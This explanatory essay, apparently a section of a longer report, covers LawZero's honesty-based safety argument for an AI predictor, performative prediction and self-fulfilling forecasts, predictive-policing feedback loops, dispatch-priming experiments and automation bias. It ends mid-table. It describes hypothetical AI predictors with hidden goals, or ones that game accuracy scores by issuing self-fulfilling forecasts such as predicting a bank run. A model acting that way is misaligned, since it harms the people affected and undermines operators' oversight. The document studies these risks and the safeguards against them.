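In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical safety argument for the predictor. The paper examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

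- **Honest:** A predictor is honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kinds of theory it can represent, and not on what the answers bring about. An honest predictor can be wrong.
- **Consequence-invariant:** Training has this property if nothing in it rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers can add those effects to the data for a later training run, but cannot use them to choose between versions in the current one.
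- **Guardrail:** Designers first specify a harmful event, *H*. For each answer, the predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the system releases the answer and if it stays silent. The system stays silent if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of *H*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by a set amount or more. A rise from 1 to 2 percent adds about 0.7.
- **Dangerous:** A predictor is dangerous if its answers over the whole period of use, despite the guardrail, raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a second limit, compared with answering nothing at all.

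The last definition measures risk by the ideal Bayesian answer, the best estimate the training data and starting assumptions support. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that overlooks it still counts as safe.

The main result sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal answers. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

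probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small.

The paper supports a small *R* with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem does not assume independence, and a neural network's errors are rarely independent. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause thousands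 of these errors at once. According to an appendix, dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by coincidence. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove it.

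The safety case also assumes that even the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because small risks from many answers can add up to a large one. Readers who doubt that *C* is small can rely instead on the simpler result that, given enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal one and becomes as safe.

### Objections and replies

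The paper raises and answers several objections. One is that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors might learn to make the world easier to predict, as Bostrom feared of oracles. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data are fixed, so changing the world can't improve the predictor's score during training. This removes the incentive an ordinary oracle has to make the world more predictable.

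Training might still accidentally produce a network that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. The reply is that such a network would need a coordinated set of wrong answers to do serious harm, and such sets are rare at every level of loss. The strength of this reply depends on how accurate the estimates of *R* and *C* are.

A network's answers also may not reflect everything it has learned. The design therefore has the system write out intermediate claims in ordinary language and estimate the probability of each one. A false justification should then conflict with other estimates and raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold information that it never writes out.

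Outside mathematics and science, most training text consists of unverified claims, so the predictor might learn what people say about a subject without learning what is true. To prevent this, training must include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for why someone made it. The paper assumes that true facts will usually explain the data best, since one fact can account for many people's statements, and says that researchers should test this assumption on a real system. It does not yet give a complete method for sorting raw text into facts and claims.

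LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim concerns the danger of hidden goals, and the announcement says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The false gun alert at Kenwood High School was an honest mistake in this sense.

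The people who deploy the predictor also have to define the harm and decide how much risk to accept. The guardrail is designed on the assumption that silence is the cautious choice. That assumption fits a question about how to make a poison much better than it fits an emergency warning, because withholding a correct warning can lead to deaths.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers have studied how predictions change outcomes without assuming that the predictor has a hidden motive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the applicant more likely to default, because the loan is harder to repay. The bank's next dataset then contains more defaults among people it had judged risky.

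In the standard theory of machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use. *L*(*a*, *b*) is the average error of model *b* on the data that appear when people act on model *a*.

- A model *s* is performatively stable if *L*(*s*, *s*) ≤ *L*(*s*, *b*) for every other model *b*. No other model would do better on the data that *s* produces, so retraining on those data gives *s* again.
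- A model *o* is performatively optimal if *L*(*o*, *o*) ≤ *L*(*b*, *b*) for every other model *b*. It has the lowest error when each model faces the data that it produces itself.

The two can differ, as the paper shows with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent, plus one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 70 percent raises the chance to 74, a forecast of 74 raises it to 74.8, and repeated corrections settle at 75. That is the stable forecast, because it equals the chance of heads that results from it.

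The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. The true chance of heads is then only about 77 percent, so the forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. Exaggerating lowers the error because it pushes the true chance of heads further from 50 percent, where the result is hardest to predict.

Companies often retrain their models when the data shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable model under certain conditions, mainly that a small change in the model does not change the data too much. If it does, retraining can fail to reach a stable model.

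### When two forecasts are both honest

A stable forecast is honest in the sense that it matches what happens after people hear it. But there may be several such forecasts, with very different results. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50 percent, few depositors withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 50 percent or more, many do, and the chance is 98 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 98 percent are then both correct, but publishing the second will probably destroy the bank.

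Scoring the AI on accuracy makes this worse. The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, for the low forecast and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020, for the high one. An AI that chose its forecast to get the best score would therefore predict the run. It could do this without any hostility toward banks if it had an accurate model of how depositors react.

The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this incentive and adds that attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even if they never reach a self-consistent forecast. *Predicting perverse donors*, another forum post on purely predictive AI, says that how far such a system could push people depends on whether strange outcomes are more self-confirming than ordinary ones and whether the AI can search widely enough to find them. A weak forecaster will probably consider only outcomes like those in its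 data, but a very capable one might find a forecast that leads people to do something nobody had thought of.

The usual theory of proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a paper from 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without it. In their version of the bank example, a forecast *p* leads to a run with probability

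*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

This gives self-consistent forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent. Repeated correction moves the forecast away from 60 until it settles at 10 or 90, depending on where it starts. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so scoring on accuracy does not favor the one that makes a bank run unlikely. A forecast of 100 percent makes a run 94.6 percent likely, which lowers the expected error to 0.054. That is the best score of any forecast, even though 100 percent overstates the chance of a run and is the worst forecast for depositors.

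Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this conflict is common. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. For questions with two possible outcomes, they can design a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to self-consistent as they like, provided they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But such a rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and it can still favor one self-consistent forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee a forecast that close to self-consistent.

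Their more practical suggestion is to change the training procedure. In each round, the developers hold people's reaction to the last forecast fixed and adjust the new forecast to match it. In the coin example, this is the series of corrections that ended at 75 percent. The result is honest under suitable conditions, and the procedure doesn't reward the system for steering toward a particular outcome. In the bank example, however, the starting forecast determines whether the procedure ends at 10 or 90 percent, so the system may cause a bank run even though it has no preference for one.

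### How far the LawZero framework solves the problem

The 2025 plan for Scientist AI suggests asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence, so, like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, the answer may be wrong once people read it. Bengio and colleagues take a different approach in the 2026 paper. Their predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given forecast, and ordinary program code around the predictor decides which forecast to publish. The code looks for a number *q* that satisfies

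*q* = the predicted probability of the event, given that the system publishes *q*.

If several numbers qualify, the code chooses among them using rules that people have written and audited. One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In the newspaper example, the system would publish 5 percent, which would be both honest and good for depositors.

This deals with the incentive, because training never rewards the predictor for choosing the outcome that is easiest to predict. The forecast can still change the outcome, however, and whoever writes the rules now has to choose which outcome to favor. Most people would agree on that choice for a bank run, but in an election where either of two forecasts would come true, "lowest harm" has no agreed meaning, and the person who writes the rule helps choose the winner. The system as a whole still only reports, but its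 operators now select the report partly for its effects.

Some situations have no self-consistent forecast. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road when the predicted chance of a jam is below 50 percent and avoid it otherwise. A jam is 90 percent likely if they crowd onto the road and 10 percent likely if they avoid it. Even the closest forecast, 50 percent, is wrong by 40 percentage points, because drivers then avoid the road. In the paper, the code may publish the forecast with the smallest such error.

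The approach also requires the predictor to predict how people will react to its forecasts, and it may have little data on this before anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear whether training on these cases would help with a bank run or an election. The safety proof covers a single predictor, not several systems that respond to each other's forecasts.

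### Crime forecasts that follow the patrols

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Officers record more crime in the places where they spend more time, so their records can confirm a forecast even if it has no effect on crime. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied PredPol, a widely used program. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts that they showed it marked predominantly Black neighborhoods as crime hotspots and so reinforced existing inequities. Arrests there then became new training data, which sent still more police to the same places.

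A city with two districts, North and South, shows how the loop works. Both have the same amount of crime, and each patrol discovers one crime a week on average wherever it goes. Because of past patrols, the police have recorded 60 crimes in the North and 40 in the South. The software divides 100 patrols in proportion to the record, so 60 go north and 40 go south. A week later, the record stands at 120 and 80, and the software recommends the same split. This can continue for years without the police learning that the districts have equal crime.

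If the police instead send every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, all 100 go north. The record becomes 160 to 40 after one week and 260 to 40 after two. The original difference of 20 crimes decides where every patrol goes, and nobody is collecting data that could correct the record.

The record also exaggerates real differences in crime. Suppose the North has twice as much crime as the South, so each patrol there discovers two crimes a week instead of one. Both districts start with 1,000 recorded crimes, and patrols again follow the record. Dividing patrols in proportion to actual crime would send two-thirds of them north. But the North's record grows faster because each patrol there finds more crime, and that growth brings in more patrols. By the time the South's record has grown tenfold, the North's has grown about a hundredfold, and 91 percent of patrols go north. This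 takes about 11 years with these numbers, and the North's share keeps rising afterward.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves, in a mathematical model, why forecasting software can keep sending police to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Patrols find more crime where the software has already sent them, and the paper corrects for this by changing the data that go into the software without changing the software itself.

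Dividing the number of discovered crimes by the number of patrols has this effect in the two-district city. When 91 patrols find 182 crimes in the North and 9 patrols find 9 in the South, the software receives the figures 2 and 1 and sends two-thirds of the patrols north. In the city with equal crime, it receives 1 and 1 and divides the patrols evenly. The method needs some patrols in each district, because a district that nobody visits produces no figure.

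Checking the forecasts against later records would not have revealed the problem. In the city with equal crime, the software forecasts that 60 percent of recorded crime will be in the North, and the later records match. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make forecasts that no practical test can tell apart from the true outcomes. The police need information that does not depend on where they patrolled in order to find the error.

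Residents' crime reports provide some of this information, since people can call from a district with no patrols. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the feedback loop but cannot entirely remove it without a correction to the patrol data.

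## Experiments on how dispatched information changes police decisions

Crime forecasts influence where officers go. The information that comes with a call can also influence what they see and do once they arrive, an effect called dispatch priming.

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) estimates from a Guardian newspaper database that in 55 percent of police shootings, dispatch had told the officers whether the person was armed. The paper adds that some callers falsely report a weapon to get a faster response. The 55 percent figure does not show that these messages cause shootings, because armed people are more likely both to prompt such a message and to be shot. To measure the effect of the message, researchers have to vary it and keep the scene the same.

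### Taylor's experiment

The criminologist Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested how dispatched information affects decisions to shoot in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), a randomized experiment with 306 active officers in a firearms simulator. The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and had 11 years of experience on average, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*. Each officer stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard a dispatch about a possible trespass, in which an unfamiliar white man was walking around a house in a residential neighborhood and looking in the windows.

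About 100 officers heard nothing more. The others heard a randomly chosen update on the way. Half heard that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and half that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone". The screen then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out his right hand and, depending on the version of the video, pointed either a phone at the officer as if to film or a handgun as if to shoot. About half of the officers saw each version.

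| Update from dispatch | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Police1's account and a University of Colorado Denver press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), give the same figures for the phone video. Because Taylor assigned the updates at random and the video was identical, one sentence from dispatch was the only systematic difference between the groups. But only about 50 officers given each update saw the phone video, so the percentages correspond to roughly 14, 31 and 3 people. A rough calculation puts the effect of the false gun report at between 16 and 52 percentage points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

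A false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot the man with the phone, and a correct report of a phone reduced that share by almost four-fifths. Taylor says in the press release that other researchers expected officers always to err on the side of their own safety. If they did, the report of a phone should have made little difference, since a man who had just been on the phone could still draw a gun.

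A correct report of a gun could not reduce errors in this experiment, because every officer shot the man with the gun anyway, but it might have made them shoot sooner. Taylor had the impression that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the gun came out, though Police1 calls this anecdotal. If the impression is right, a false reassurance could get an officer killed.

A gun detector that only sends alerts can report a gun, but it sends nothing when it recognizes a phone. It therefore exposes officers to the harm of a false report without giving them the benefit that Taylor measured from a correct description of a harmless object. A human reviewing the image could supply that description. Taylor did not test corrections sent after a report of a gun, so his results do not show how much of the first report's effect a correction would undo.

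When Taylor talked to the officers afterward, they often explained their choice by the way the man took the object out of his pocket. Taylor told the Inlander that none of them mentioned the dispatch update (*Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*). He attributes the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes and overlook evidence that does not. If officers do not notice this bias in themselves, a police department cannot measure an alert's influence by asking them about it.

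The man moved as if drawing a gun, and the officers had no time to talk to him or find cover, so the 62 percent is not an estimate of how often officers shoot people holding phones on the street. But similar mistakes do happen. Taylor cites a case in which police responding to a call about an elderly man "brandishing a revolver" killed him when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket. Taylor thinks it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold reports of weapons or officers to ignore them, and recommends tactics that give officers more time to look.

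### A later test in virtual reality

A smaller experiment did not find the effect. In *Virtual reality for law enforcement training* (2022), 77 volunteers at an international policing conference put on headsets and responded to a call about an unknown man acting strangely. The experiment randomly varied whether they received a priming message and whether the man held a gun or a phone. The message had no significant effect on their responses, but the law enforcement officers made more accurate decisions than the other volunteers.

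This result is weak evidence against dispatch priming. Only 49 percent of the volunteers worked in law enforcement, and each of the four combinations of message and object had about 19 people. An experiment with groups that small would fail about four times in ten to detect an effect as large as the one Taylor found from the false gun report. The result still gives some reason to doubt that the effect is equally strong in every setting. A larger replication with active officers would be more informative than either study alone.

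### The decision to shoot as a running total

Taylor measured how often officers fired, but a false report could lead to the same mistake in different ways. An officer might arrive almost ready to shoot, or might arrive without leaning either way and then see the phone as more gun-like than it is. Johnson and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with the drift diffusion model, which psychologists commonly use to study choices between two options.

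The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts somewhere between an upper limit, which means "shoot", and a lower one, which means "don't shoot". Each moment of looking adds a little noisy evidence. A gun pushes the total upward on average and a harmless object pushes it downward, and the person acts when it reaches either limit. Three quantities determine how often the person shoots:

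- *α* is the distance between the limits. A more cautious person has a larger *α* and needs more evidence.
- *β* is the starting point, as a share of that distance. A value above 0.5 is a bias toward shooting before any evidence arrives.
- *δ* is the average rate of gathering evidence, called the drift rate. It is positive if the evidence points toward shooting and negative if it points away.

If the random noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

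probability of shooting = (1 − *e*<sup>−2*δβα*</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−2*δα*</sup>).

With made-up values of *α* = 2, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = −1, an officer would mistakenly shoot an unarmed man holding a phone 12 percent of the time. If a false warning raised the starting point *β* to 0.6, the error rate would rise to 19 percent. If the warning instead made the phone look more like a gun, halving the drift rate *δ* to −0.5, the error rate would rise to 27 percent.

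In either case, the officer can bring the error rate back to 12 percent by waiting for more evidence. The average decision then takes about 65 percent longer than it did without a warning if the starting point has shifted, and four times as long if the drift rate has halved. Taylor's advice to gain time is therefore sound under both explanations, but it is much harder to follow if the warning changes how officers read what they see.

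### What a warning changed

Johnson and colleagues tested students and police officers on a computer task. A message appeared for two seconds, followed by one to four empty street or park scenes, and then a man holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In the version with messages, the message always gave the man's race correctly. On half of the trials it also stated that he was armed, which was true 75 percent of the time. Participants knew the weapon information would usually, but not always, be correct.

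One of their studies included 100 officers from a large Midwestern department, some of whom did the task with messages. For these officers, a correct warning reduced the rate of failing to shoot armed men from 25.0 to 14.5 percent, while a false warning raised the rate of shooting unarmed men from 13.3 to 21.7 percent. Even people who knew that some warnings were wrong made more errors when they received a false one.

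These figures give a rough estimate of how often warnings must be correct to do more good than harm in this task. Every 100 correct warnings prevented 10.5 errors, and every 100 false warnings added 8.4. If both kinds of error count equally, warnings reduce total errors when more than about 44 percent of the warnings are correct. If shooting an unarmed person counts as five times as bad as failing to shoot an armed one, the required share rises to 80 percent. The required share is the positive predictive value an alert system would need under the same conditions. The estimate is rough because the absence of a warning was also informative. Only a quarter of the men who appeared without one were armed.

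Johnson and colleagues fitted the model to both the choices and the response times, and found that warnings strongly affected the drift rate. After a false warning, evidence that an unarmed man was harmless built up more slowly. They suggest that a warning may lead people to look for confirmation instead of exploring the scene. This would also explain why the officers in Taylor's study talked about the man's movement, which they may really have seen as more threatening.

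Contrary to what Johnson and colleagues had predicted, people who had just read that a man was armed had a starting point further from the decision to shoot. To check whether the model was measuring the starting point properly, the researchers ran another study in which students earned more points for shooting in one round and for holding fire in the other. The starting point moved toward whichever choice earned more points, as it should. The unexpected result appeared again in the study with 100 officers and still has no clear explanation, but it counts against the simple idea that a warning makes people ready to fire before they see anyone.

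James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argue that button-press tasks give little insight into how officers behave in the field, and they tested 80 patrol officers in realistic deadly force simulators instead. Taylor's simulator also comes closer to a real encounter than button presses do, but each of his officers made only one decision. Johnson and colleagues could estimate a drift rate because each of their officers made 160 decisions.

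### Race and advance information

Without an advance message, students shot unarmed Black men in 23.1 percent of trials and unarmed white men in 18.3 percent. In the model, race affected their drift rate. When an advance message gave the man's race, the racial difference disappeared, even if the message did not mention a weapon. Having more time to think about the description may help people control a stereotype, as Johnson and colleagues suggested before running the studies.

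The officers showed no significant racial difference in their errors, with or without messages. Without a message, they started closer to a decision to shoot when the man was Black. Johnson and colleagues explain that the officers waited for more evidence than students did, so this small initial bias had less influence on their final choice. In a simulation based on the officers' data, raising the amount of evidence needed for a decision eventually removed the racial difference in errors.

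They found no clear bias in the officers' starting point once a message had given the man's race, but this result is less certain than the one for students. For messages that gave both race and a weapon, the range of plausible values still included a bias as large as the original. The messages also always gave the correct race, whereas a caller may get it wrong. The experiment tested only how people treat someone in front of them, so it cannot show whether false warnings bring police to Black people more often.

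### How an uncertain call becomes a firm message

Information about an emergency call usually passes through at least one other person before it reaches a police officer. A call-taker answers the emergency line, chooses an incident type and enters it into a computer, and a dispatcher then reads the details over the radio. *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020) follows one call through these steps by analyzing the recordings word by word. The call led to the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor who had returned from a trip to find his front door jammed.

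The caller reported that two men had pushed their way into a house. She also said she did not know what was happening, and that the men had suitcases and might live there. The call-taker asked whether they might have been breaking in, and she said she had no idea. He suggested it again, then asked which apartment they "broke into". She repeated that they might live there and might have had trouble with the key.

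The dispatcher announced a possible breaking and entering in progress, with two suspects who had "barged their way into the home" and had suitcases. The dispatcher left out the caller's doubts. The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a possible sign of innocence, but in the dispatch they sounded like part of a burglary. The officer drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. Six minutes later, after an argument, he arrested Gates for "loud and tumultuous behavior in a public place".

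Gillooly, a former call-taker, attributes the escalation to the job's incentives. The software requires call-takers to pick a category rather than simply pass on what a caller said. They learn in training that sending too many officers is a smaller mistake than sending too few, and they can face discipline for underestimating a danger. Radio messages also have to be short. Police in Cleveland killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol, in 2014. The dispatcher had not passed on the caller's remark that the gun was "probably fake".

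Gillooly acknowledges that a single case cannot establish what would have happened after a more careful message. The arrest also depended on how the two men behaved toward each other. But the recordings show exactly where the uncertainty disappeared. She proposes a box in the dispatch software that call-takers could tick when a caller is very unsure. A gun detector's confidence score could reach officers in the same way, but only if the dispatch software and the radio message can include it.

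### Call-takers who rate the same calls differently

*Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) examines whether such choices affect officers more generally, using 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch center in southeast Michigan. Some call-takers were much more likely than others to rate the same type of call as high priority, a tendency Gillooly calls alarmism. Officers classified each call themselves at the scene, so she could compare their classifications with the call-takers' ratings.

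Simply comparing calls rated high with calls rated low would prove little, because every call-taker would rate a truly dangerous call high. Gillooly instead relied on the fact that calls reach call-takers almost at random, so alarmist call-takers should receive about the same mix of emergencies as their calmer colleagues. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a policy organization, she checked this for 31 call-takers and found that the caller's problem, the season, the neighborhood and the responding police agency did not predict how alarmist the call-taker was.

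This allows an instrumental variable analysis. Suppose that alarmist call-takers rate 60 percent of a type of call as high priority, and calmer ones rate 40 percent that way. Officers at the scene then rate 18.4 percent of the alarmists' calls as high priority, compared with 10 percent of the calmer call-takers' calls. The 20-point difference in dispatch ratings led to an 8.4-point difference at the scene. Dividing 8.4 by 20 gives 0.42, so a high rating from dispatch raises the chance of a high rating from the officer by 42 percentage points.

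These inputs are invented, but the 42-point effect is Gillooly's actual estimate. It applies to borderline calls, which different call-takers would rate differently. The effect was strongest for mental health crises. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, officers were six times as likely to rate a mental health call as high priority if an alarmist call-taker had handled it, and twice as likely to do so for an assault call.

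The calculation assumes that call-takers influence officers only through the priority rating, which is doubtful because an alarmist call-taker may also write more frightening notes. Even if the notes contribute to the effect, officers would still be responding to what dispatch told them, which is the conclusion that matters for alert systems. A more serious limitation is that Gillooly measured how officers classified a call, not whether they used force. Some officers may have kept the existing category to save time.

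Officers do correct some errors. Gillooly's 2020 article cites older studies in which officers, after arriving, downgraded 20 to 40 percent of all crime calls at some centers. Officers therefore do some of the filtering that many defenses of reporting-only systems rely on, but the message they are supposed to check also influences how they check it.

### Which gun calls get the most serious label

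Call-takers' choices can also depend on whom a call is about. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024), a preliminary economics paper, studied calls in Columbus, Ohio, that may have involved a gun. A call-taker might label a domestic conflict, for example, as "person with a gun" or as something less threatening, such as "domestic dispute".

The label given to a call determines who is sent. "Person with a gun" requires at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle, as well as a sergeant and a helicopter. A suicide attempt requires two officers, one of whom should have training in crisis intervention. When a suicidal person has a gun, either label could apply, and the choice affects whether the first officers to arrive are prepared mainly for a fight or for a conversation.

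Pandey could not assign race at random, so she looked for calls that were otherwise similar. She removed any mention of race from the summaries call-takers had typed, then used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An algorithm sorted the calls into 275 groups with similar descriptions. She then compared calls about white and non-white people within the same group and police precinct.

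In domestic conflicts, non-white people were 9.6 percentage points more likely to receive the label "person with a gun", about a third above the rate for white people. The difference was 6.2 points in mental health crises and 1.5 points in other gun-related calls. Officers also made more arrests in domestic conflicts when the person was not white. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Pandey accounted for the dispatch decisions, but she calls the link between those decisions and the arrest gap suggestive, not causal.

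The summaries may leave out details the call-taker heard, such as terror in a caller's voice. If those details differ by race for reasons other than bias, the comparison could overstate bias. It could also understate bias. If call-takers already describe non-white people as more threatening in the summaries, comparing calls with similar summaries hides part of the bias. The Columbus results are therefore weaker causal evidence than Taylor's random assignment or the nearly random assignment of calls in Michigan.

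### Messages from people and alerts from machines

The messages in these studies came from human dispatchers, call-takers or experimenters, and no study compared a machine's warning with the same warning from a person. Officers might discount warnings from a machine that has often been wrong, or they might trust it more than a nervous caller because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An experiment like Taylor's could measure the difference by giving two groups the same report of a gun and telling one group that it came from a camera system.

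The source of an alert will matter less when officers never learn it. If a dispatcher turns the alert into "man with a gun at the school", officers hear much the same sentence as the officers in Taylor's experiment did. The dispatch priming results therefore apply most directly when a person relays the alert by radio, and less directly when officers see the image themselves, since a clear picture could correct the message before they arrive.

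Machine alerts may also bypass some of the human judgment that Gillooly and Pandey studied. Pandey left out automated alerts, including those from the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, because dispatch staff make few decisions about them. Call-takers therefore have no chance to exaggerate a particular alert or to question it. How serious the message is then depends mostly on the threshold and label that someone chose when setting up the system. If they set the threshold too low, every officer who receives the alerts is in the same position as an officer whose calls all come from the most alarmist person in the dispatch center.

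## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice

A police department can have a person review the software's alerts and cancel wrong ones before they reach officers. This safeguard depends on the reviewer catching the software's errors. The main reason to doubt that reviewers will do so is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

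Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, calls them by their usual names, errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms an alert that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, as when a guard overlooks a real gun on a camera feed because no alert has appeared. People also make both mistakes without any bias, because a picture is hard to read. Experiments therefore have to compare people who have seen the machine's output with people who have not, or compare people's performance when the output is right and when it is wrong.

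### Matching faces after seeing a label

Police have arrested innocent people after investigators accepted a false face match, so it matters how well people check these matches. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person.

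One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label on each pair reading "same person" or "different people". One read that the labels came from a computer, and the other read that they came from a human. The researchers printed two versions of each labeled booklet, so that a pair labeled "same person" in one version was labeled "different people" in the other. They excluded 33 people who failed an easy check with celebrity faces and analyzed the other 343 people's ratings of 12 difficult pairs.

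| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

People still rejected three-quarters of the false matches labeled "same person", but they accepted about a third more false matches than people who judged the faces without a label.

The license plate example from earlier had 19 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones. Reviewers who performed like the volunteers given a "same person" label would pass about 14 of the correct alerts and 12 or 13 of the wrong ones, raising the positive predictive value from 28 to 52 percent. Reviewers who performed like the volunteers without labels would raise it to 58 percent. Biased review is much better than none in this example, although it cancels about five correct alerts and nearly half of the remaining alerts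 are wrong.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what the labels changed. The theory assumes that each pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Let *H* be the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of false matches that they accept. Let *z* be the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

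sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and threshold *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

People could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label. Sensitivity was 1.24 when the label was "same person" and 1.38 when it was "different people", a difference within the margin of error. But people accepted a weaker resemblance as a match when the label was "same person", and their threshold was clearly lower (0.05, compared with 0.27 for "different people"). Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not remove the bias.

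Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers were told it came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they were told it came from a human. Yet 18 percent of the volunteers asked about human judgments of identity said they did not trust them, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computer judgments. The similar effects of the two labels give some reason to expect that Taylor's results with human dispatchers also apply to machine alerts.

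The volunteers had no special training, but they had unlimited time and clear photographs. Labels influence people more when conditions are harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels had more influence when masks hid part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on the algorithm when they had to hurry. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the labels despite instructions to ignore them.

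### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested professionals, who might be expected to resist wrong advice better than volunteers. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group of radiologists.

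| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
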